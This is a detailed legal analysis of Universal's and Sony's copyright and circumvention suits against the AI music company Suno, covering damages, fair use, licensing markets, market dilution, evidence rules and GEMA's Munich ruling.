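Suno will owe no infringement damages if the court accepts its fair use defence. If the defence fails, the labels must prove their case for each recording, and several rules could reduce the number of recordings they can claim for.

The first is registration, because an owner can normally get statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For recordings made before 1972, the infringement must come more than 90 days after the Copyright Office indexed the recording. Suno argues that some registrations are invalid. In 2025 the labels pressed Suno to concede that they owned further works and that these were "eligible for statutory damages", according to Suno's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026).

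Treating each album as one work could reduce the count much further. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and in 2010 a federal appeals court in New York allowed only one award per album. Universal's list probably contains many whole albums, because it includes some artists' complete discographies. If all 60,202 recordings came from ten-track albums, the maximum in the second case would fall to about $900 million. But the appeals court that covers Massachusetts asks whether each part has economic value of its own. The labels have the better argument under that test, because people buy and stream single tracks.

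Juries also rarely award the maximum. In 2009 a federal jury in Boston found that a student, Joel Tenenbaum, had wilfully infringed 30 songs by sharing them online, and awarded the labels $22,500 per song. The appeals court upheld the award in 2013. At that rate, Suno would owe $1.37 billion across the two cases.

A Virginia jury awarded much more in 2019, $1 billion against the internet provider Cox over about 10,000 works. But a large award can be overturned, and Cox never had to pay this one. Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March. That ruling concerned liability for customers' infringement, so it does not help Suno, which the labels accuse of doing the copying itself.

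A settlement would probably cost less per work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). At that rate, Suno would pay about $182 million for the recordings in both cases. However, Universal and Sony would probably want a settlement to cover all of their recordings in Suno's data, which number in the millions, and to set terms for future use.

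The theoretical maximum of $9.11 billion is about 1.7 times Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, while the ordinary minimum is less than 1% of the valuation. The roughly $400 million Suno raised this year is a better guide to what it could pay than the valuation, which estimates the worth of the whole company. An average award of about $6,600 per recording would use up that amount.

Even an award well below the maximum could put Suno in serious trouble, which gives the labels a lot of bargaining power. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the labels lengthened their list to gain this leverage, because a potential $9 billion bill would make Suno more likely to settle and take licences.

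### Was the copying wilful?

Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. This depends on Suno's state of mind when it made the copies, so a decision in 2026 to retire the models cannot change whether its copying in 2023 was wilful.

As evidence of wilfulness, the labels quote an early investor who told Rolling Stone that Suno needed to build its product "without the constraints" of deals with labels. Suno admits that the magazine printed the remark. Suno can point to letters it exchanged with the labels' trade body before the lawsuit, in which it argued that training was fair use. An honest and reasonable belief in fair use can prevent a finding of wilfulness even if the fair use defence fails.

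Suno's stronger claim, that any infringement was innocent, looks much harder to prove. The statute generally rules it out if the defendant had access to published copies of the recording that carried a copyright notice, and record companies routinely print one on their releases. Courts have applied the rule even to people who downloaded songs without seeing the packaging.

The labels may try to use the rebuild against Suno. Sony has done this with Suno's rival Udio, arguing that Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" underscores how unlawful its earlier copying was (Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*). But a federal rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a defendant's later improvements to prove earlier fault, so that people are not afraid to fix problems. Suno could cite the rule to keep the jury from treating v6 as an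 admission of fault, although a judge might still let the labels mention v6 for another purpose, such as showing that licensing was feasible.

Retiring the earlier models helps Suno in one respect, by ending a period in which wilful infringement was becoming easier to prove. The labels sued in June 2024, so Suno knew what they objected to when it released v4 that November and further models after that. If Suno copied the labels' recordings again to train those models, it did so while they were suing it for the same thing.

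### Can Suno avoid an injunction by stopping first?

In the first case, the labels ask for an order barring Suno from circumventing YouTube's protection or infringing any of their rights. They do not limit the request to particular models, so the order could also govern how Suno trains v7.

Retiring the earlier models would not end the case, because the claims for damages would remain. Suno will probably argue that it has already stopped the disputed conduct, but US courts are wary of this argument because a defendant could stop when sued, have the claim dismissed and start again. Under the voluntary cessation rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a claim becomes moot (leaving the court nothing to decide) only if the defendant makes it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur.

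Even if the request for an injunction survives, the labels have to prove both a real danger of further infringement and harm that money cannot repair. Suno has pleaded that damages would be an adequate remedy. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Suno has some good evidence that it won't return to its old models. It promised Warner that it would retire them, announced this publicly on 10 August and moved its customers to v6. But Universal and Sony cannot enforce a promise made to Warner, and Suno has less reason to avoid repeating its earlier training because it still insists that the training was lawful. It could strengthen its position by making a binding promise to the court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a trademark dispute as moot after Nike had irrevocably promised not to sue over the other company's shoes.

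None of this will protect Suno from an injunction if the labels prove their allegations about v6.

### Destroying the training files and the weights

A court that finds infringement can order the destruction of the infringing copies as part of its final judgment. The order can also cover equipment used to make such copies, and the statute's examples include moulds and master tapes. The labels in the first case have not expressly asked for destruction, but they do ask for any further relief the court considers proper.

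The labels could most easily target Suno's stored audio files, since a saved recording is plainly a copy. To target the weights, they would have to show that the weights either contain copies of the recordings or are a means of producing them. It could help that, according to their complaint, a song made with Suno began with the spoken tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the user's prompt did not mention him. If the model reproduced that sound from an actual recording, its weights must contain enough information to do so. Suno denies that such similarities show what it trained on.

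In July the Munich court found that a Suno model had memorised material in training, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The finding supports the idea that a model's weights can contain copies, though the court was applying German law.

Retirement probably makes an order to destroy the old weights more likely. A year ago, such an order would have shut down Suno's business, and a judge would have had to weigh that harm against the benefit to the labels. Now Suno would lose only models it says it no longer needs. An order that also covered v6 would be far more damaging to Suno and much harder for the labels to get. Settlements can also be milder, as when Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but kept its models.

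### The separate claim over YouTube's "rolling cipher"

Universal and Sony's claim under section 1201(a) does not depend on training at all, only on how Suno got the audio from YouTube.

Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, summarised the labels' account of how YouTube protects its media files. Each video has two web addresses. The public one leads to a page with a video player. The other leads to the media file itself, and YouTube hides that address by encrypting it with a "rolling cipher", an algorithm that changes periodically. According to the labels, yt-dlp gets past the cipher and saves the file.

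The parties dispute whether the cipher controls access or only copying. The statute bans bypassing an access control, but for a copy control it bans only dealing in tools that bypass it. Suno (2026) told the court that the cipher is "a copy control, not an access control", since anyone can stream the recordings for free.

Judge Saylor did not accept that free streaming settles whether YouTube controls access. He compared YouTube with DVDs, which film studios encrypt so that only licensed players can play them. In an earlier case, an appeals court found that a company called VidAngel had circumvented an access control by decrypting discs with other software, even though anyone with an ordinary player could watch the films. The judge wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, the encryption would stop being an access control if the studios included a free player with every disc.

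Suno relied on a different case, about printer cartridges, in which the court said that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door is unlocked. Judge Saylor saw no equivalent open route to the recordings on YouTube. As far as the complaint shows, people can reach them only through YouTube's player, which presumably has to decipher the hidden address too.

The judge left open how yt-dlp works, which could decide the claim. Using the authorised process without permission, for example by logging in with someone else's password, is not circumvention. The code of yt-dlp is public, and the program typically reads and runs the deciphering instructions in YouTube's own player script. Suno could call this the authorised process. The labels could answer that YouTube meant those instructions only for its own player, much as the studios gave their keys only to licensed players.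 He expected that the truth might lie in a "gray area". According to PayAuthors, the two sides had until 20 November to gather facts on this claim, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027.

Udio made the same argument in New York and has had no more success so far. Judge Hellerstein's *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let Sony's claim go ahead on 15 April because he could not tell from the complaint how YouTube's measures work. He did not decide whether the comparison with DVDs holds, so Judge Saylor went further four months later. In May, Judge Hellerstein also allowed a claim by independent musicians over both YouTube and Spotify, as MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reported. In August, Tony Justice's group of independent artists won a similar ruling against Suno, according to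 Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026).

These four rulings mean only that the claims are plausible, and both companies can raise the argument again once there is evidence. When Judge Hellerstein ruled, an appeals court in New York was considering a related dispute between the stream-ripping service Yout and the labels' trade body. The appeals court's decision would bind him but not Judge Saylor.

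The Munich court has gone further than any of the American judges. It found that Suno circumvented the cipher and therefore lacked the "lawful access" that a European exception for data mining requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

### Who can sue over YouTube's lock, and for how much?

Suno argues that the labels have no standing, citing in part a rule that only a "person injured" by circumvention may sue. The labels say the circumvention injured them by making Suno's mass copying possible.

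The labels seem to have the stronger argument here. The statute defines circumvention as bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", which suggests that Congress meant to protect copyright owners like them. But the injury they claim depends on the copying having been unlawful. If the court decides that training was fair use, Suno can question whether the downloads harmed them.

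Damages for circumvention run from $200 to $2,500 per act. (This $200 is unrelated to the $200 minimum for innocent infringement.) If Suno downloaded every listed recording from YouTube exactly once, the totals would be:

| Damages per act | First case (560) | Second case (60,202) | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $112,000 | $12.0 million | $12.2 million |
| $2,500 | $1.4 million | $150.5 million | $151.9 million |

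The actual number of acts could be lower if some recordings came from elsewhere, or higher if Suno downloaded some more than once. The sums are small compared with those for infringement, but the labels could win them even if Suno wins on fair use. The labels argue that fair use is no defence to circumvention, citing a 2024 appeals court ruling, *Green v. Department of Justice*. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno's lawyers called the claim "a gambit to try to evade" the fair use doctrine.

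The new training data does not help Suno with this claim. If Suno broke the law, it did so when it downloaded each file. The music Warner later supplied for v6 does not change how Suno got Universal's recordings in 2023. At most, the licences make Suno less likely to use yt-dlp on YouTube again.

### How far back can the labels go?

The three-year time limit applies to circumvention as well as infringement. The first case should fall within the limit, because the labels filed it less than a year after Suno launched. Suno has pleaded the time limit there too, but in a single sentence without details.

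The second case is more exposed to the time limit. Universal and Sony filed it on 18 September 2026, so Suno can object to claims that arose before 18 September 2023. If Judge Saylor had let them add the recordings to the first case, they could have argued that the additions counted as filed in June 2024. Suno lists the time limit among its defences in the second case as well, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

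How much Suno gains depends on when the three years begin. Federal courts in Massachusetts start counting when the copyright owner knew or should have known about the infringement. Suno launched in July 2023, so it would have to show that the labels should have discovered the copying within its first seven to eleven weeks, when the tool was a test version on the chat service Discord. Suno can point out that the labels later called it "obvious" what the model was trained on, but they did not have the fingerprint results until January 2026.

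The Supreme Court has never decided whether the three-year deadline to sue starts when the owner discovers the infringement. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), it assumed so and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for infringement more than three years old. If the Court later decides that the three years start with the copying itself, Suno could escape liability for some of its earliest downloads.

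Even then, Suno might not escape many awards. Each new copy starts its own three-year period for suing, and Suno trained v3 and its successors after the launch. If it processed a recording in 2023 and again in 2024, the labels could sue over the later copy and still collect the full award for that recording. Suno would benefit only for recordings it last copied before 18 September 2023. It might argue that brief copies in a computer's memory do not count.

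Retirement will matter more for owners who have not sued yet. If Suno has stopped training on the old files, it is no longer making new copies that restart the time limit for suing. Universal and Sony have known since January 2026 which of their recordings matched, so for copies made before then, they probably have until January 2029 at the latest to sue over the millions of recordings they left off their lists.

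### What survives retirement

Suno has withdrawn the earlier models from its service, but much of the material it used to build them and much of the music they generated still exist.

Suno still had the old training files in November 2025, when the labels' experts fingerprinted them. The data that Suno says it is preserving for the court almost certainly includes these files, since they are the main evidence in both cases. It is not known whether Suno has kept a working copy for its engineers or stores everything separately for the lawsuits.

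The old weights very probably survive too, though Suno has not mentioned them specifically in public. A company in a lawsuit has to keep evidence that may be relevant, including electronic files, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. The weights are relevant because experts could use them to test whether the models memorised recordings, and perhaps to find out what v6 inherited. Suno therefore cannot safely delete them yet, even to prove that it will never use them again. After the cases end, it can choose whether to delete them, unless the court orders it to do so.

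Songs are the most visible thing the earlier models leave behind. Many users have released them on streaming services, where Suno could not easily recall them. No public count exists, but at the rate reported in July, 7 million tracks a day, the models would have generated more than 200 million in a month. Most of these probably never left Suno's site. In the first case, Universal and Sony do not currently claim that the songs themselves infringe, so the songs' continued existence does not directly add to the damages. The labels do use the songs as evidence that AI music is crowding the market. According to PayAuthors, their second complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July.

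Since 3 September, Suno has limited downloads to 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers, 60 a month for Premier subscribers, and seven in total for free users. Its new terms also forbid users to get around these limits, including by "stream ripping".

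## Do the new licences weaken Suno's fair use defence?

The new licences somewhat weaken Suno's fair use defence, because they let Universal and Sony argue that an AI company can pay for training music and still sell a popular product. But US judges disagree about whether a copyright owner can count unpaid training fees as harm. The labels may do better by arguing that cheap AI songs crowd human recordings out of the market.

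Fair use is a defence, so Suno has to prove it. Section 107 of the copyright statute lists four factors for courts to weigh together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

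Judge Saylor has not yet applied these factors to Suno. He must follow the Supreme Court and the First Circuit, the appeals court for Massachusetts, but neither has decided a case about AI training. He can consider rulings from other courts but does not have to follow them.

### The first three factors

On the first factor, courts mainly ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a different purpose or character from the original. In its 2024 answer, Suno argued that it copied recordings only to analyse how music works, and that nobody hears those copies. It cited rulings that let Google scan library books for a search index and let a plagiarism checker store student papers. It also cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which Accolade copied Sega's code to make competing games for Sega's console. Suno told the court that no American case had gone against this kind of "intermediate"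 copying.

That is no longer true. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Ross's tool did not show the headnotes to its users. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a law professor's critique, says the judge barely explained how Ross differed from Google or the plagiarism checker, except that Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Suno has the same difficulty because it trained on music and supplies its customers with music that competes with it.

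UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment argue that Suno's songs serve the same purpose as their recordings, which is to "entertain, evoke emotion, and stoke passion", and that Suno had no reason to use the recordings except to generate competing music. They rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that licensing a Warhol portrait of Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on.

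Suno prefers two June 2025 rulings about books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training a language model "quintessentially transformative" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. But people use those models to write code, answer questions and draft emails, and only occasionally to produce something like a novel. Suno trained its models on music to make music, so the labels have a stronger argument on the first fair use factor than the writers who sued Anthropic and Meta had.

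The source of the copies may matter too. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found the training itself to be fair use, but treated Anthropic's downloading and keeping of pirated books as a separate use that the training did not excuse. If Judge Saylor follows him, Suno could win on training and still owe damages for the audio files it saved. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) says the labels wanted to add their stream-ripping allegations because *Bartz* excuses training only when the developer starts with legitimate copies, which is slightly different from what Alsup held.

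The second factor favours the labels because songs are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones. Courts rarely give this factor much weight.

The third factor is more open. The labels hold it against Suno that it copied whole recordings. But courts accept complete copying when the purpose reasonably requires it, and both California judges accepted it for books. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that even in the case Ross lost, the trial judge decided the second and third factors in Ross's favour. He gave more weight to the first and fourth, which Thomson Reuters won.

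### Did Suno need all those recordings?

Suno told the court in 2024 that a tool like its own must learn from "essentially as many" examples "as can be located". When v6 came out, Brody suggested that data mattered less, telling Music Business Worldwide that many of the things that improve the models "are actually not the data" they are trained on. The labels can quote him in court because the hearsay rules allow a party to use statements that the other side's executives make about their work.

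The remark makes it harder for Suno to argue that it had to copy nearly everything, but it doesn't show that Suno could have started with much less. Brody was explaining why v6 is better than earlier models, and a developer may need a huge collection to get a model working at all before design and tuning begin to matter more. v6 also benefited from preferences supplied by users of those earlier models.

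Brody's remark also causes problems for the labels. They allege in their complaint that Suno could not make such convincing music without training on their recordings. Suno can now point to v6, which it says is its best model and contains no Universal or Sony data. If that is right, the labels' recordings contributed less than they claim, and their share of Suno's profits should be smaller. The labels need to show that v6 inherited what the earlier models had learned from their recordings, or that Warner's catalogue was an adequate substitute. Showing the second would help them on fair use, because Suno could then have bought what it needed.

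Suno can win without proving that its copying was strictly necessary, but a judge may be less sympathetic to a company that copied what it could have licensed. Judge Chhabria was not persuaded by predictions that paying for works would stop AI development. He wrote that if the companies needed the works as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

### Are unpaid licence fees a harm?

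The labels say in their complaint that Suno threatens "the future market for licensing sound recordings to generative AI companies". They still called it a future market in August 2026, nine months after Suno's deal with Warner. The deals with Warner, BMG and Believe let the labels point to an existing market, in which Suno shares revenue with companies that supply music for training.

Music Business Worldwide reported that Sony already cites Udio's licences against Udio. Universal can go further and cite its own licence to Udio as an example of the kind of licence Suno avoided paying for.

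Suno's best reply is that the argument is circular. Suppose a record label began to sell licences to critics who quote lyrics in reviews. If courts counted unpaid licence fees as harm, the label could end fair use for those critics just by offering the licences. An unpaid fee is a loss only if the copyright owner had the right to demand it, which is what the court has to decide.

US courts have tried to avoid this circular reasoning by looking at the kind of market the copyright owner describes. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York counted the fees that publishers lost when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles. A clearing house already sold permission to photocopy, and the court said it would consider markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The labels can argue that training licences for music now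 meet that description.

In 2006 the same appeals court reached the opposite result in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a case about concert posters reprinted in a history of the Grateful Dead. The publisher had paid other owners for images in the book. The court held that these payments did not prove the publisher needed permission for the posters, because it had used them for a transformative purpose. Suno can argue the same about its three deals, since a company may pay for cleaner files, artists' cooperation and an end to a lawsuit even if it believes the law lets it copy for free.

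These cases suggest that the licences alone will not decide whether the defence succeeds. If Judge Saylor finds the earlier training highly transformative, he will probably disregard the lost fees, as both California judges did. If he thinks Suno used music for much the same purpose as the labels, the licences become strong evidence of harm.

Judge Bibas did count lost fees in the Ross case, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross had proved the market existed by paying a third party for material after being refused a licence. Ross replied that there was no market, since it was allegedly the only company that used headnotes for AI. Suno could hardly make that argument about music, because several AI companies now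 pay for it.

The Third Circuit ruled on 29 September 2026 that Ross's copying was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, but does not mention whether it accepted the reasoning about training licences, the point that would matter most to Suno. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed other differences, noting that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the big AI companies compete with authors. The labels are better placed on creativity than Thomson Reuters was, while Suno falls somewhere in between on competition, because its customers get new songs rather than a replacement for a particular record.

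The US Copyright Office took a middle position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on AI training released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The Office thinks unlicensed training should count against the developer under the fourth factor where licences are available. Where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, it sees no working market to harm. Universal and Sony control millions of recordings between them, and each could have licensed a catalogue in a single contract. That weakens any argument by Suno that nobody can negotiate with the owners of tens of millions of recordings, although the argument is fair for the internet as a whole.

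### Do deals made after a lawsuit show a real market?

Suno can also argue that the licences reflect the cost of a lawsuit rather than the value of music as training data, since a company facing a theoretical $9 billion in damages may pay for a licence it doesn't think it needs. Warner was suing Suno when the two made their deal, and BMG's agreement settled claims over past use. Believe had been blocking Suno's songs from distribution.

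In the patent case *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should not have heard about a licence that another company had signed to settle its own case shortly before trial, because the pressure of litigation made the price a poor guide to the patent's value.

Brody gave Suno some further help on this point when he said that the deals were mainly about building new products with artists, and that seeing them as a way to acquire training data was "the wrong way to think about these partnerships". If so, most of what Suno pays is for other things, and the training part of the price would be hard to separate from payments for remix products, the use of artists' names and, in Warner's case, an end to litigation. But the statement also shows that Suno regards licensed data as a normal part of a commercial partnership, and Brody said that changing the data helped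 to make the industry "more comfortable".

The objection casts more doubt on the price of a licence than on the existence of a market. Few people pay for a right that nobody enforces, so most licences are signed under some threat of legal action. Some buyers have also signed deals when they were not being sued. Klay, a start-up that says it trains only on licensed music, announced agreements with all three major music companies in November 2025. Spotify has signed deals with Universal and with Merlin, which represents independent labels, for a tool that will let fans make covers and remixes, though a licence for such a tool need not cover training.

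Timing is a bigger problem for the labels. Suno began copying in 2023, and all these agreements came at least two years later. The statute refers to the "potential market", so the labels can argue that the later deals show a licensing market was likely to develop. Suno can answer that it had no licence to buy when it built its first model. It would help to know whether Suno asked any label for a licence in 2023, and how the label responded.

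### Market dilution

The labels have a second theory of market harm, called market dilution, that doesn't depend on licence fees. A copy usually harms the market for a work by replacing it, as when someone downloads a pirated album instead of buying it. Under the dilution theory, a model can do harm without reproducing any particular song, by generating so much music so cheaply that human recordings lose listeners and income.

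The labels describe two ways this could happen. Streaming services typically pool subscription money and divide it according to each track's share of streams, so every stream of an AI song leaves a little less for everyone else. A business that needs background music for an advert could also generate a soundalike "at virtually no cost" instead of licensing a recording.

As evidence, the labels cite Deezer's finding, mentioned by PayAuthors, that AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July 2026. In October, Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that these accounted for only 1–3% of streams. It also said that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually because people use bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties.

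The two sets of figures give very different estimates of the harm. If AI tracks receive 3% of streams and a service pays for all of them, human artists lose 3% of the pool. That loss falls to less than 0.5% if 85% of those streams are fraudulent and the service refuses to pay for them. The share of uploads, which the labels emphasise, is a poor guide to income because most new tracks of any kind attract almost no listeners.

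Deezer's figures also cover every AI music tool, so the labels would have to show how much of the total came from Suno. Even if Suno's users had uploaded all 90,000 tracks, that would be about 1.3% of the 7 million songs Suno generates each day. But the streaming figures could understate the harm. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which other services may not do. The figures also exclude people who listen to songs on Suno itself, and companies that have stopped buying background music. Under the fourth factor, a court considers what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and the labels can point to how fast uploads have grown.

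v6 also strengthens a more basic objection, that the labels have to connect the flood of generated songs to the copying of their recordings. If v6 generates just as many songs from licensed music, Suno can argue that the flood would have happened without the copying. The labels would again answer that v6 is not a clean comparison if it learned from the earlier models. They can also say that the copying gave Suno a head start of at least two years, during which it won its users and most of its funding.

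Suno also has legal objections. US copyright law lets anyone record an imitation of a recording, so Suno can argue that Congress chose to allow this kind of competition. In its 2024 answer, Suno compares the labels to earlier incumbents alarmed by new technology, including musicians who campaigned against records in the 1930s and tried to ban synthesizers in the 1960s. The comparison is only partly fair, because building a synthesizer didn't require copying millions of recordings. In its latest answer, Suno goes further and pleads that the labels have suffered "no provable injury".

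### How judges have treated the two theories

Judge Alsup rejected dilution in *Bartz*. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and said that copyright does not protect authors against that. Judge Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching children does not let one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, and included songs among the works AI could flood the market with. Meta still won, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its model had diluted the market for their books.

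An article in the National Law Review points out that Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not needed for his decision and so has no force as precedent. The article also says, misleadingly, that the Copyright Office found no support for the theory in the statute or earlier cases. The Office did admit that this was "uncharted territory", but it endorsed the theory because the statute covers any effect on the potential market. It used music as an example, saying that a model trained on sound recordings to generate new ones is meant to occupy the same place in the market and satisfy the same desire for entertainment.

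| | Was the training transformative? | Do lost training fees count? | Does dilution count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* (books) | Yes, highly | No | No |
| *Kadrey* (books) | Yes, highly | No, circular | Yes, with evidence |
| *Ross*, trial court (legal summaries) | No | Yes | Not at issue; Ross competed directly |
| Copyright Office report | Depends on the use; at most modestly for a music generator | Yes, where licences are available | Yes |

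Judge Saylor could therefore reject the argument about licences and still rule for the labels on dilution. If he followed *Kadrey*, he would want figures, such as an economist's estimate of how much Suno's songs have reduced streams or licensing fees for recordings like those in the case. It is not entirely clear which side has to supply them. Suno carries the burden of proving fair use, but Judge Chhabria ruled against authors who brought no evidence of their own. According to Sterne Kessler, the appeals judges at the Ross hearing questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis at all.

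The next significant ruling may come from California, where Universal, Concord and ABKCO's publishing companies are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that neither training Claude on the lyrics to 499 songs nor Claude's reproduction of lyrics is fair use, as PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports. In April Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling, arguing that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

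The judge's comments so far are mixed. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she appeared open to the fair use defence for training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify too. At another hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

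A win for Anthropic would be of limited help to Suno, because lyrics are a tiny part of Claude's training data and use, whereas music is Suno's whole business. If Anthropic loses because Claude reproduced lyrics, Suno can point out that Universal and Sony don't currently allege that its songs infringe their recordings. The judge's view of lost licence fees would apply more easily to Suno's case.

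### Could a jury hear about v6?

Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence could keep the labels from using some of the evidence about v6 and the licences.

Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier fault. In the standard example, a shop repairs its steps after a customer falls, and the customer cannot present the repair as proof that the shop was careless. Suno can argue that v6 is the same kind of later improvement.

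The labels would say they are using the licences as evidence that a market exists, not that Suno was at fault. They could also use v6 to show that licensing was feasible, but only if Suno disputes that. Suno could avoid this by conceding that it could have bought licences, but the concession would help the labels on the fourth factor.

Rule 408 covers settlements. Neither side may use a settlement, or an offer to settle, to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim. The rule exists so that people can settle without creating evidence against themselves. It probably affects Suno's three deals differently:

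| Deal | Connection to a dispute | Suno's objection under Rule 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled Warner's claims in the first case | Strong |
| BMG | Settled past use, though BMG was not a plaintiff | Reasonable, if BMG had disputed that use |
| Believe | Announced as a partnership, with no mention of past use | Weak, unless the contract also settled a claim |

Universal and Sony can argue that even Warner's contract has two parts, a settlement of the old claims and a licence to use music for future models, and that they need only the licence as evidence. Some courts also apply Rule 408 only to the claim that was settled, which here was Warner's. Suno would answer that Warner sued alongside Universal and Sony over the same training, and that Suno would not have agreed to either part of the contract without the other.

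A judge can also exclude evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors might reason that Suno would not pay for music now unless it had owed money before. Judge Saylor could limit that risk by letting the labels mention that licences exist but excluding the prices and the settlement, or by telling the jury what it may use the evidence for.

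Suno may want the jury to hear about v6 as well, in the hope of lower damages. But once it brings up v6, it can hardly object when the labels ask why it didn't license music from the start. If the case reaches a jury, the jurors will probably hear something about v6. They are much less likely to hear the terms of the Warner settlement.

Judge Saylor will see this evidence well before any jury does. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a jury may settle disputed facts, but whether those facts amount to fair use is a legal question for judges. The lawyers will have to argue about Rules 407 and 408 when they ask him to decide the case without a trial, because he should rely only on material they could present in admissible form. If asked for an injunction, he would decide without a jury whether Suno is likely to infringe again, and Rule 407 would not stop him from considering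 v6 for that purpose.

### When the court could decide

PayAuthors gives the current schedule for the first case, which Judge Saylor amended on 30 October 2026:

- 20 November 2026: end of fact-finding on the YouTube claim. Most other fact-finding was due to end on 30 September.
- 28 January 2027: initial expert reports. Here the labels' economists can set out their evidence on licensing and dilution.
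- 22 June 2027: dispositive motions, in which each side can ask the judge to rule without a trial. The earlier deadline was 9 April.

No further change appears to have been reported by early December. After the June deadline, each side will need time to answer the other's motion, and the judge will probably hold a hearing, so a decision on fair use could be delayed until 2028. The losing side would almost certainly appeal to the First Circuit.

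Fact-finding in this case ended in September, so the labels had little time to ask about v6 or the BMG and Believe deals, though they had ten months to ask about the Warner agreement. To get the newer contracts or v6's training records, they may have to wait for the second case or persuade the judge to reopen fact-finding.

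## How do the claims by songwriters, publishers and collecting societies differ?

Songwriters, publishers and collecting societies are suing Suno mainly over compositions, which the labels' two cases do not cover. A collecting society licenses songs for many songwriters and publishers and passes on the money. Unlike Universal and Sony, these claimants can object to a generated song that repeats a protected melody without reusing the original recording. Suno's new licences may also benefit them less than the labels, because a licensed recording can contain an unlicensed song.

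Several of these claimants are suing outside the US. The German collecting society GEMA's case in Munich has produced the most detailed ruling on Suno's models so far.

### GEMA's six songs

GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno had not responded to repeated requests to take a licence. Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided most of the case in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026, six weeks before Suno released v6.

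GEMA's case concerned v3.5 and v4 and the music of six songs. It made no claim over the lyrics or the recordings. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six, and told the court that it had taken them only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024.

To test the models, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, chords or rhythm. They entered the same prompt several times for each song and gave the court the one result they thought showed the infringement most clearly.

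| Song | Made famous by | Times GEMA entered the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Helene Fischer | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | Alphaville | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | Boney M. | 14 |
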